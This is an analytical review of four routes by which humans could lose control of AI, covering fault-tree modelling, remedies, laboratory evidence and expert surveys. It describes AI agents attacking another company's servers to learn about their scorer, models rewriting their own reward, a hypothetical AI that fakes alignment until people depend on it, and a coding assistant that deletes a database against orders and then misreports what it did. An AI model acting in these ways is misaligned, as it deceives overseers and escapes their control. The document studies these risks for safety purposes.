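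Another objection is that owners and voters would keep their legal powers. Shareholders could still dismiss an automated manager, and voters could elect a government that promised to limit AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these powers may mean little if nobody understands the decisions or if the state no longer needs its citizens' cooperation. They also mention the English landed aristocracy, which started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and the owners of AI companies would resemble the entrepreneurs more than the aristocrats. The example shows that old wealth can lose its influence, which is a concern for most shareholders, but it does not show that all humans would lose theirs.

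The comparison with rentier states has a similar weakness. Norway earns a great deal from oil and has remained a stable democracy, probably in part because it was one long before it found the oil. Countries that already have strong courts and elections might therefore keep them even when AI companies pay most of the taxes. However, Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials. No country has yet had a state that needs almost none of its people, so it is unknown whether voting rights would survive there.

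A more general reason for doubt is that two centuries of automation have not removed human control. Machines took over weaving, washing and arithmetic, and people moved to other work and mostly became richer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines each replaced a narrow set of tasks, which left people free to do more complex ones, whereas AI might eventually do almost all mental work. They also give a simple model in which wages rise while AI automates the first tasks and collapse shortly before it can do the last ones. If the model is right, rising wages would not show that people were safe.

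The reply depends on AI becoming able to do almost everything, including jobs that people prefer a human to do. If even a tenth of valuable work still needed people, companies and states would have to pay and persuade them. People might also pass laws reserving certain jobs for humans, like those that now require human judges and juries. Such laws would be easiest to pass while voters still have economic power, but they would also seem least necessary then.

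## What each route assumes and how the routes combine

The four routes to losing control require very different things from people and from AI. An agent released by a lone enthusiast would have to survive while much of the world hunted for it, whereas a gradual handover requires only AI that works well enough for people to stop doing the work themselves. The table describes each route in its most typical form.

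| Route | Who must act, and how many can | Does anyone intend harm? | How capable must the AI be? | Must it be misaligned? | How fast? | One AI or many? | Why can't people regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single actor** | One person or small group, out of anything from a dozen insiders to millions of users | Sometimes | Very: it has to survive against defenders with AI of their own | Not if its creator tells it to ignore later orders | Days to months | One model, probably in many copies | Copies run on machines that nobody can find |
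| **Organisational** | Staff of one frontier developer, out of a handful | No | Very: it has to get past the developer's safeguards and then survive outside | Usually | Months of missed warnings, then hours or days | One model, perhaps as many agents | It is established elsewhere before staff understand what happened |
| **Competitive** | Two or more developers or states | No, but they knowingly accept a risk | Very, though weaker checks make its task easier | Usually | Years of racing, then perhaps weeks | One winner's system, or several | Nobody stops in time, because stopping alone means losing |
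| **Gradual handover** | Millions of firms, officials and customers | No | Good enough to replace most workers | Disputed | Years or decades | Many | People depend on the systems for food, income and services |

### Where analysts disagree

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compared seven well-known stories about how AI could take power. They found three questions were enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI abilities jump suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and how the systems' goals are wrong. In the classic story, often called "brain in a box", a single system becomes superintelligent so fast that the world has barely changed. In the production web and both parts of Christiano's essay, the takeover is slow and involves many systems. In another slow story, one AI among many buys extra computing power, improves itself faster than its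 rivals and eventually defeats them.

The three questions don't cover who built the system or why. A brain in a box could come from a hobbyist, a careless company or a company racing its competitors, and events after the first day might be the same in each case.

In a fast story, people may make only one mistake, but the AI has to take over the world from almost nothing. In a slow story, the AI can be much weaker because it already runs factories, drones or government offices, but people have to keep deploying it for years despite accidents. Competition is therefore a much more important part of slow stories, since it explains why nobody stops. OpenAI's pause in training after the Hugging Face attack suggests that companies do react to warnings, but they may soon carry on. A much deadlier accident might produce a much stronger reaction.

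Analysts also disagree about misalignment. Clarke and Martin separate outer from inner misalignment, which roughly correspond to goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. They compare the slow stories by how far the systems' goals are from human ones. In the first part of Christiano's essay, AI systems pursue a fairly rich set of measures of how well things are going. In the production web, as they interpret it, the systems simply maximise output. The cruder the goal, the sooner the systems do visible harm, so people get more warnings but have less time to act on them. The production web therefore needs stronger competition than Christiano's story to explain why people ignore the warnings.

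Clarke and Martin count something as an AI takeover only if the systems in charge have goals that are undesirable by human standards. This leaves out the gradual handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people could lose their influence even if every AI system followed its instructions. The word "disputed" in the table reflects this difference.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares sudden and gradual loss of control on seven dimensions. In sudden loss, a single competent AI causes a catastrophe through a simple chain of events. In gradual loss, many agents affect each other through feedback, and nobody intends the result. The paper's main text lists the AI's competence in gradual loss as variable, but its summary lists the AI as competent. Gradual loss seems possible with either competent or incompetent AI, because people might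 hand decisions to systems that make them well, or to systems that make them badly in ways nobody can check.

The paper's precedent for sudden loss of control is the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% six months earlier, but the military still overthrew him, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. The comparison shows how quickly an established government can fall to an organisation it relied on. But the plotters already had an army, which an AI system would first have to acquire unless the country had automated its armed forces.

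The distinction between one AI and many poorly fits the group of agents involved in the Hugging Face attack. There were many agents, but they ran on only a few models. Similar habits from training may have made it easier for them to cooperate, though not all of them did.

### The assumption each route can least afford to lose

The single-actor route depends most on wide access to dangerous systems. If only the staff of a few companies had access to such a system, the danger from millions of unlikely attempts would disappear. A malicious insider or a well-meaning researcher who misjudged the risk could still release it, but a company can vet and monitor a few hundred people.

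The organisational route depends more than the others on ordinary training producing models that work around their limits. A badly run company with harmless models would have outages and lawsuits, but its models would not try to escape. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022, in one of the threat models that Uuk and colleagues review, that the most straightforward way of developing advanced AI will probably lead to loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures. The behaviour of the agents at OpenAI supports part of this argument, since training had rewarded some of their probing of other systems. It does not show that such a model could stay out of control permanently.

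The competitive route assumes that making a system safe takes extra time. If a safe system were as quick to build as an unsafe one, racing harder would not make a disaster more likely. The assumption seems most likely to hold for the slow, expensive tests that look for rare and catastrophic behaviour.

Gradual handover depends on AI becoming able to replace people almost everywhere, because people keep some influence as long as others need their work. This assumption is the hardest to test in advance. AI systems are taking over more tasks every year, but this would also be happening if they were going to stop well short of taking over nearly all of them.

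### How one route feeds another

A single disaster can involve several routes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company that spends less on information security because it is in a race. One of its systems leaks, and someone with malicious intent gets hold of it. This example combines competition, organisational failure and a single malicious actor. Competition can also spread dangerous abilities without a leak, because a company that is behind may publish its model's weights to win users from the leader.

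In another of their examples, a race and a weak safety culture lead a research team to mistake general progress for progress on safety. Suppose the team trains a model to follow complicated instructions more reliably. The model makes fewer errors, so it seems safer, but it can also do more damage if its goals are wrong. It is also a better product, so rivals hurry to match it, and everyone has less time to learn how to control the next model.

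Dependence on AI makes all the other routes more dangerous because it raises the cost of switching systems off. Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that an AI system has escaped control. If it has and they do nothing, the harm is *L*, while shutting it down costs *C* and prevents the harm. Shutting it down is worthwhile if

$$pL > C, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If *L* is 1,000 and *C* is 10, the officials should act as soon as they think an escape is more than 1% likely. If hospitals and food deliveries come to rely on the same system and *C* rises to 200, they should wait until it is more than 20% likely. They may be just as careful as before, but the system gets more time to spread while they look for evidence.

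A misaligned system might even wait for people to become dependent on it. In a story by Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI passes its developer's safety tests by pretending to be aligned, then behaves helpfully while people could still easily shut it down. It starts to pursue its own goals only when it is so widely used that switching it off would be extremely disruptive.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* suggests that in the most severe incidents, governments might have to shut down power as well as computer networks, which could disrupt supply chains and life-support equipment. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring services, because dormant copies of the AI could remain on other devices. The paper recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and backup power, partly because officials are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it.

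One route can also make another less likely. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as one reason he wants to slow AI development, so a failure inside one company may have eased competition a little. A larger accident could have the opposite effect if it damaged the institutions or the trust between governments that an agreement would need.

### Drawing the routes as a fault tree

Critch and Russell's decision tree is based on fault trees, which use two kinds of gate to connect a failure at the top to the events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it have to happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's first large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety.

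Capability, propensity and opportunity, the three conditions for active loss of control, belong under an AND gate. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking in AI models, likewise requires the first two together. A simple tree for the four routes could look like this:

**Humans lose control of AI for good if any of these happens (OR):**

- **Single actor (AND):** someone obtains a system that could survive without an owner; they release it or lose command of it; defenders fail to remove it.
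- **Organisation (AND):** a model tries to get out; technical safeguards fail; staff do not stop it in time.
- **Competition (AND):** developers fear losing to each other; no law or agreement restrains them; one of them deploys a system that its weakened checks cannot contain.
- **Handover (AND):** AI does most of the important work; people lose the skills or influence to take the work back; nobody reverses the change while it is still affordable.

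If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities of the events below it. At an OR gate, the formula for at least one success among many actors applies again, except that each event can have its own probability.

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a more detailed tree for the brain-in-a-box scenario. Its AND gates join six conditions, all of which must hold for a catastrophe: AI can improve itself to superintelligence, someone builds an AI that can start this process, containment fails, humans fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI doesn't develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from causing harm.

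A disaster that requires six conditions can look remote or likely, depending on the probability assigned to each. If each had a 50% chance, given that the previous ones had happened, the overall probability would be 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. Because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, the one for containment is the chance that it fails against an AI that has already become superintelligent. That chance could be high even if containment would probably hold against an average AI.

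Barrett and Baum were unsure whether some gates should be AND or OR, so they marked them "AND/OR?". For example, developers could build safety into an AI at the start or train it to be safe as it improves, but nobody knew whether one of these measures would be enough or both were necessary. Barrett and Baum did not assign any probabilities, but the difference can be illustrated if each measure has an independent 30% chance of failing. If either measure is enough, the AI is unsafe only when both fail, which has a probability of 9%. If both are necessary, the AI is unsafe when at least one fails, which has a probability of 51%.

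Fault trees also cannot easily show a loop, such as a race that weakens a company's checks and so produces better products, which speed up the race. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that covers only some scenarios can underestimate the total risk, so its result is best treated as a lower bound.

### A worked example

The following probabilities are invented and cover some fixed period, such as 20 years. The competition route includes only cases in which developers knowingly accept a danger because of their rivals, so that no disaster is counted twice. If nobody at the company recognised the danger, the case belongs to the organisational route.

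| Case | Single actor | Organisation | Competition | Handover | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 3% | 5% | 4% | **12.4%** |
| No single-actor risk | 0% | 3% | 5% | 4% | **11.5%** |
| Centralised development | 0.2% | 6% | 1% | 4% | **10.8%** |
| Centralised, with poor checks | 0.2% | 10% | 1% | 4% | **14.6%** |

The starting total is 1 − (0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 12.4%. Eliminating the single-actor risk reduces the total by less than one percentage point, because the other three routes remain.

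Governments might instead put all advanced development into one closely guarded project. Few outsiders could then obtain a dangerous system, and the project would face little competition, except perhaps from secret projects abroad. But it would run more powerful systems in one place, and no other developer could check its methods or offer a different approach. If this doubled the organisational risk to 6%, the total risk would still fall to 10.8%. Centralisation would increase the total risk only if it raised the organisational risk above about 7.7%.

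The difference between 6% and 10% is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about such a figure. Jackson and colleagues argue that risk models can be useful even when their totals differ, provided they identify the same remedies as most effective. Even that agreement would be hard to reach on centralisation.

The example also assumes that removing one route leaves the others unchanged. On that assumption, removing competition from the starting case would bring the total to 7.8%. But with no rivals to beat, companies might test their models more carefully and guard them better. If this halved the organisational and single-actor risks, the total would be 5.9%.

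### What shared causes do to the sums

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their inputs are independent, and that this assumption is "rarely justified". Checking it takes a lot of work, because 5 inputs form 10 pairs that might be related and 10 inputs form 45.

If the starting probabilities for the four routes are right, the total must be between 5% and 13%. It would be 13%, the sum of the four, if no two of the disasters could happen in the same future, and 5%, the largest of the four, if the others happened only in futures where the competitive disaster also happened. The 12.4% for independent routes is close to the maximum, and a shared cause that makes the disasters more likely to happen together will lower it.

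For example, suppose there is a one in five chance that AI progress is extremely fast, and that the four risks exist only in that case. To give the same averages as before, the risks in that case would have to be 5%, 15%, 25% and 20%. The chance of at least one disaster would then be 52% if progress is extremely fast and 10.3% overall.

At an AND gate, shared causes can instead raise the combined risk. The organisational risk of 3% could come from a 30% chance that a model tries to escape, a 20% chance that technical safeguards fail and a 50% chance that staff do not stop it in time. Multiplying these figures assumes that the three failures are unrelated. But a model that is better at planning might be more likely to try, and better at breaking through safeguards and hiding from staff. If the three failures overlapped as much as possible, the risk would be 20%, the smallest of the three figures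 and nearly seven times the original estimate. Wrongly assuming that the failures are unrelated could therefore cause a more serious error here than at the OR gate.

Shared causes also change which remedy is best. In the example with extremely fast progress, removing the whole competitive route without changing the speed would cut the total from 10.3% to 7.1%, while halving the chance of extremely fast progress would cut it to 5.2%. In practice, an agreement between rivals might both reduce competition and make extremely fast progress less likely.

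### Comparing remedies

Different routes need different remedies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* suggests checks on customers' identities for intentional harm, and better accountability and study of past failures for unintentional harm. Identity checks could stop some single actors, but they would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which involved no malicious customer.

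**Restricting access** to the most dangerous models is the most direct remedy for the single-actor route. It also keeps those models from many people who could find their faults or use them for defence, and leaves decisions about them to a few companies. In the worked example, it could reduce the total by less than one point. The case for it is much stronger if *N*, the number of people able to release a dangerous system, is about to grow quickly.

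**Protecting weights from theft** has fewer drawbacks. It makes a leak like the one in Hendrycks and colleagues' example less likely, and it helps a leading company keep a lead that gives it more time to work on safety. It does not stop a company from publishing weights on purpose. Strict secrecy could also make organisational failure more likely if it prevented staff from sharing warnings.

**Outside audits** help with both the organisational and competitive routes, because an auditor can notice problems that staff have come to accept and can tell rivals whether a company is keeping its promises. Auditors need extensive access to be useful, and each person with access could leak or misuse a model. A good audit might also encourage customers to trust a system with decisions the auditors never tested, which would speed up the handover of decisions to AI.

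**Agreements between rivals** could reduce several risks by giving everyone more time. Their effect on the single-actor route depends on who joins. Open-weight models lag the leading companies' models by a few months, which gives defenders a head start. Defenders would lose it if the leading companies paused for longer than that while open-weight developers continued at the same speed. An agreement would therefore have to cover open-weight developers too, or allow defensive work to continue.

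**Limits on delegation**, such as requiring trained people who can take over from an AI, are the main remedy for gradual handover. They also make a shutdown less disruptive, which helps with every other route. But they cost money, so companies and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. They can also conflict with defence, because a human who has to approve each step may be too slow to stop an attack by fast AI agents. Automatic circuit breakers, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends for accidents among interacting systems, avoid some of this delay, but an AI system deliberately resisting control might learn to avoid triggering them.

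### Remedies that concentrate power

Several of these remedies give a small group more power. Restricted access favours a few companies, and a single national project would favour one government. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, warns that a handful of companies could absorb much of the economy and then take over governments or be taken over by them. He proposes hard limits on the computing power anyone may use to train or run AI, and strict legal liability for highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems. He thinks governments could enforce the limits through the companies that make the specialised chips, because there are few of them.

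Limits that apply to everyone don't favour one competitor, but somebody has to enforce them. An official who can switch off other people's computers could use that power against political opponents. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an international off-switch for AI systems that countries including the United States, the United Kingdom and China would establish together. An international switch would be harder for one government to abuse, but the countries might disagree about when to use it, and an attacker who gained access to it could cause enormous damage.

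The fault tree leaves out part of the danger of concentrated power. Chin and colleagues point out that control is relative, so one group may have it while another has lost it. If a government had the world's only advanced AI and the AI obeyed every order, the government would be in control, and the event at the top of the tree would not have happened. But citizens might have no way to remove that government. Hendrycks and colleagues count a totalitarian regime that nobody could overthrow as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

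A project run jointly by several countries, each with the right to halt a training run, would make such a regime less likely. But it would be slower, and more people would have access to the weights.

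## What the evidence and expert judgement say about each route

The worked example used invented probabilities because nobody knows the real ones. Researchers have tested how AI models behave, collected scenarios from the literature and asked experts for estimates, but this work covers some routes much better than others.

### Laboratory tests of dangerous behaviour

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a review of the quality of the laboratory evidence. They drew on earlier threat models to list eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, and graded 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies covered more than one property, so they graded 25 results in total.

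Three of the researchers judged each result on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether a test measures the right thing. A model that seems to recognise a test, for example, may only have seen the same questions during training. Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They could rate each kind as reasonable, needing caution or insufficient.

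A single "insufficient" made a result speculative. Two "reasonable" marks and no "insufficient" made the property highly plausible, or highly implausible if the study had found against it. The remaining results were weakly plausible or weakly implausible. Uuk and colleagues then combined the results for each property:

| Property | Meaning | Results | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs in pursuit of a goal | 7 | Weakly plausible |
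| Situational awareness | Knowing about itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge | 6 | Weakly implausible |
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans independently | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score its work | 2 | Weakly plausible |
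| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning the wrong goal from training that rewarded the right behaviour | 1 | Weakly plausible |

They rate loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This grade describes the evidence rather than the probability, so a very likely danger could receive it if the studies were poor. It was also close to the best grade available. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity, so each needed top marks for both other kinds of validity to count as strong evidence. Only one study received them, and it found that models lacked situational awareness.

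One of the two replication studies reported that models could copy themselves, but the other tested the separate skills involved and found that models fell short. Neither showed a model surviving for long on its own. The self-preservation studies put models in an artificial crisis, and in one study a harmful act was the only way for the model to protect its goals. A model that chose that act may have been playing a role or solving what looked like a puzzle.

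In one study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks where cheating was increasingly easy. Some models then rewrote their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. Even a very low rate could matter in ordinary use. If an agent did something similar in one task out of 1,000, it would happen 1,000 times a day at a company running a million tasks daily.

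The grades depend on how strict the raters are. The three raters all agreed on 60% of the 75 individual marks. Uuk and colleagues estimate that stricter raters would call six of the eight properties speculative, though strategic deception would remain weakly plausible. More generous raters would call agency and strategic deception highly plausible, and would reverse the verdict on situational awareness. The choice of studies may also favour striking results, because the researchers prioritised influential papers.

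The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, so it covers only models available by mid-2025. In the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, the agents attacked real servers to learn about their scorer, which suggests both reward hacking and some situational awareness. The review's grades for both properties therefore look too low for current models. The attack adds little evidence about self-preservation, because the agents were not trying to survive.

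Uuk and colleagues left out passive loss of control, such as gradual handover, and cases where someone intends the AI to escape. Their review is therefore most useful for the organisational and competitive routes, in which a misaligned model gets past its developer. For the single-actor route, it helps only in judging what a released model could do.

### Why some routes leave so little evidence

A gradual handover of decisions to AI is hard to study by experiment, because researchers can't rerun an economy the way they can rerun a test on a model. The studies of people who check an AI's suggestions, and of doctors who may have lost skill, followed individuals for minutes or months, whereas a gradual handover would involve whole institutions over decades. Researchers could track how many decisions companies delegate to AI and how many people can still make them, but the clearest evidence might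 arrive only after the change had become very hard to reverse.

Deliberate release is rare, and anyone who did it illegally would have good reason to hide it. Even if dangerous agents had been widely available for ten years without a catastrophe, the risk could still be high. A 5% annual risk would be quite credible, because it gives a 60% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. Even a 25% annual risk gives a chance of about 6%. The real record is even weaker evidence, because no agent released so far has shown that it could survive a determined effort to remove it.

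Organisational failures produce incident reports only if somebody notices and publishes them. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than a careless one, so the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. The Hugging Face attack became public partly because it had a victim outside OpenAI. If the agent had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, outsiders might have had nothing to investigate.

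There is plenty of public evidence that AI developers feel competitive pressure, including policies that refer to rivals' conduct and statements by executives. It is much harder to show that a company skipped a particular test because of a rival. Managers who cut a test from eight weeks to two, for example, may also have thought it was wasteful. Internal emails might settle the question, but companies rarely publish them.

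The most dangerous abilities are hard to test even in a laboratory, and no responsible researcher would release a model onto the internet to see whether anyone could regain control of it. Uuk and colleagues conclude that strong external validity may be impossible for such properties, and that regulators should not demand the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. This is reasonable, but it makes the danger harder to disprove. Researchers who use this argument should say which results would make them less worried, such as capable models repeatedly failing realistic tests of the separate steps involved.

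### Warning signs in models and in institutions

If strong evidence may come too late, people need to know what warning signs to watch for. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a set of them. It borrows a method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who watched for troop deployments and equipment build-ups that might come before an attack. An "indicator" is something to watch for, and an "indication" is a documented case of it.

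They propose seven indicators:

- **scheming**, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing aligned
- **manipulation** of vulnerable users, operators or other AI systems
- **deception**
- **self-preservation**
- **acquiring resources** without permission
- **goal misgeneralisation**
- **drift**, in which a model's good behaviour gradually wears off

In one of their cases, from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly said that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to avoid correction. The explanation may be simpler, since language models often produce false statements and invented data even when there is nothing to conceal. Uuk and colleagues cite a comparison between research on scheming AI and the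 ape language studies of the 1970s, as a warning against seeing human-like strategy in behaviour that has another explanation.

The framework has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in products, and level 3 includes a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people's attempts to correct the systems no longer work. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place because it began in an internal test, which suggests level 1, but it harmed another company and combined several indicators, which suggests level 4.

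All seven indicators from Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the behaviour of AI systems, so none would reveal a rushed launch or a safety team that nobody listens to. They discuss institutions as background, comparing passive loss of control to Soviet citizens losing control of a political system they had helped to create. They also warn that countries with weak oversight may not notice when AI fails.

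This is a serious gap for the organisational route. A list of indicators might have helped OpenAI's staff see why the agents' early behaviour mattered, but it would not have shown that the people who first noticed the behaviour were not involved in the later decisions.

Institutions could have indicators too. A company could report how many days its testers had with a model's final version, what share of its internal tests ran without monitoring, and how many alerts its staff closed without finding the cause. To track gradual handover, a hospital or power company could report how long it could operate without its AI systems. Companies might learn to make these numbers look good, so outside auditors would need to check them. Nobody yet knows which levels should cause alarm, but the same is true of several behavioural indicators.

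### Which routes appear in published scenarios

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, searched 130 works for scenarios of loss of control. They found 40 that explained how events led to the outcome and fit at least one of four published definitions. They then kept only those with outcomes concrete enough to estimate an economic cost, which left 12 scenarios from eight works.

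They grade scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. This gives three degrees:

- A **deviation** does limited harm and is fairly easy to contain. It costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks.
- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, but people can eventually contain it, perhaps at a very high cost.
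- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded and four are strict. Stix and colleagues infer that researchers do not usually mean small incidents when they write about loss of control.

The degrees are useful, but the measurements behind them are rough. Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario gets the same score on both. But a short war and a stubborn computer fault could cost the same and differ greatly in how hard they are to stop. For one of the bounded scenarios, Critch and Russell's story of an email assistant that makes people nervous, Stix and colleagues assume that the assistant gives an extra 1% of American adults an anxiety disorder. They multiply by the average medical cost to get $6.3 billion a year, which is well above the threshold, even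 though the company could presumably switch the assistant off.

Stix and colleagues group the scenarios by outcome, such as a pandemic or a war, so the routes have to be inferred from what happens in each story:

| Route | Scenarios | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Single actor | 0 | |
| Organisational | 2 | A model deceives its developer's staff, then steals billions of dollars or helps terrorists make biological weapons |
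| Competitive | 3 | Rivals build dangerous AI because none will hold back alone (two scenarios); American and Chinese military AI systems escalate a conflict |
| Gradual handover | 4 | The production web, with two different endings; AI systems take over electricity grids; a cybersecurity AI locks out human administrators |
| Unclear | 3 | The email assistant; an AI that seeks power; an AI that releases a virus |

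Some of these placements are debatable. The two organisational stories are mostly about a cunning model and have little to do with how the company was run. The electricity and cybersecurity stories begin with people handing over control and end with AI systems blocking them, so both stories combine passive and active loss of control.

None of the 12 scenarios begins with a person deliberately releasing an AI system, even though Bengio's argument about rogue AI is well known. This is only weak evidence against the single-actor route. The other 28 scenarios were excluded because their outcomes were too vague to cost, not because they were implausible. The count reflects what researchers have written about in detail, and half of the 12 scenarios come from two publications.

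### How lists of risks describe causes

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a much larger collection, has a similar limitation. It combines published lists of AI risks into a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks by March 2026. The database grows as people publish more lists. For example, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories at once.

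Slattery and colleagues code each risk by what causes it (a human, an AI system or something else), whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. In the first version, from 2024, they attributed 51% of the risks to AI systems and 34% to humans. They classed 35% as intentional and 37% as unintentional, and 65% as arising after deployment. In the 2026 version, 1,480 risks contained enough information to code, and the cause of 21% of these was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI.

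The codes do not match the four routes well. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that knowingly accepts a 5% chance of disaster to beat its rivals does not exactly expect the disaster, but it would not be causing one by innocent mistake either. The timing code is also hard to apply, since the Hugging Face attack came before deployment in one sense but still harmed other companies.

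The shares measure how often authors mention a kind of risk, not how likely it is. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from many AI systems interacting, which is how the production web causes harm. Most authors may find such risks implausible, but it seems more likely that they were thinking about one system at a time.

### What experts expect

Surveys ask about likelihood directly, but most cover only the total risk. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and from 0% to 70% with the most extreme tenth excluded. They vary so much that the average is a poor guide to what any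 particular researcher believes.

In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely various scenarios were to have caused it. The scenarios included a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, both parts of Christiano's *What failure looks like*, war and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed widely, and no scenario stood out as the most likely. The survey predates ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest.

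The most detailed recent survey is Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, and could revise their ratings after reading each other's reasons. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if organisations took no additional precautions and then if they took practical, cost-effective ones. These are the average estimates for the risks closest to the four routes, along with the concentration of power:

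| Risk | No additional precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages are high partly because the definition of catastrophe is broad. It includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which a single severe hurricane can cause. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. A catastrophe as the survey defines it could also happen while people remained in full control of their AI systems.

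The differences between the risk estimates are small compared with their uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals are 12% to 21.6% for competition and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The risks overlap, so adding the estimates would count some disasters twice.

Precautions lowered the estimate for competition by about ten percentage points, a particularly large drop. Saeri and colleagues left each expert to imagine the precautions, which may have ranged from a treaty to a few hours of staff training. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that experts think competition is easier to deal with than, say, the concentration of power.

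The survey is less informative about the other routes. It has no separate category for failures inside a developer, and its category for weapons and cyberattacks mostly concerns people who keep control of their AI. Its five-year period leaves little time for a gradual handover. Overreliance on AI came 20th out of 24 for severity, but eighth when the experts named the risks that worried them most. They may have been thinking of harms that take longer than five years to develop or that are hard to measure in deaths and dollars.

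Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question, and also asked them to choose the most likely cause from Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources of risk. Their median estimate was 10%. On average, 88% of their answers named rogue AI as the cause, 10% the AI race and 1% organisational failure, while almost none named malicious use. Kauk warns that these are not independent judgements, since the models probably repeat what people have written, including earlier surveys. The question about causes also favours rogue AI because it could be the last step in several of the routes. For example, if a race produced a rogue AI, both "AI race" and "rogue AI" would be correct answers, but the models could choose only one.

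### Experts who find every route implausible

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects well-known researchers' estimates of "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These range from "a confident 0%" for Yann LeCun, through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio, so a lack of expertise in neural networks cannot explain their disagreement.

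The paper labels LeCun's position "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI". He has argued publicly that the wish to dominate others comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would not have it unless someone built it in. He expects engineers to give AI systems safe objectives and improve them step by step, as they did with jet engines. He thinks that if a malicious person built a dangerous AI anyway, larger and better-funded groups would have AI systems that could defeat it.

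The first argument does not cover Russell's coffee robot or the attack on Hugging Face, because neither involved a wish to dominate. The comparison with jet engines is stronger, because most technologies did become safer through trial and error, but it depends on early failures being small enough to learn from, as the Hugging Face attack was. The claim that "we" won't build unfriendly AI has to be true of every capable developer, including those in a hurry and those who disagree about what is safe.

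In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, because organisations and laws change slowly. They argue that an AI system would have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone gave it control of something important. They also think that familiar methods such as audits, limited permissions and circuit breakers can keep AI under control even if alignment has not been solved.

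This is a good objection to scenarios in which people hand great power to an untested system, but a weaker one if the system behaves well until people depend on it. Withholding access also did not protect Hugging Face, which had never given OpenAI's agents any. Slow adoption would give people more time to notice a gradual handover, but the handover can still be hard to reverse.

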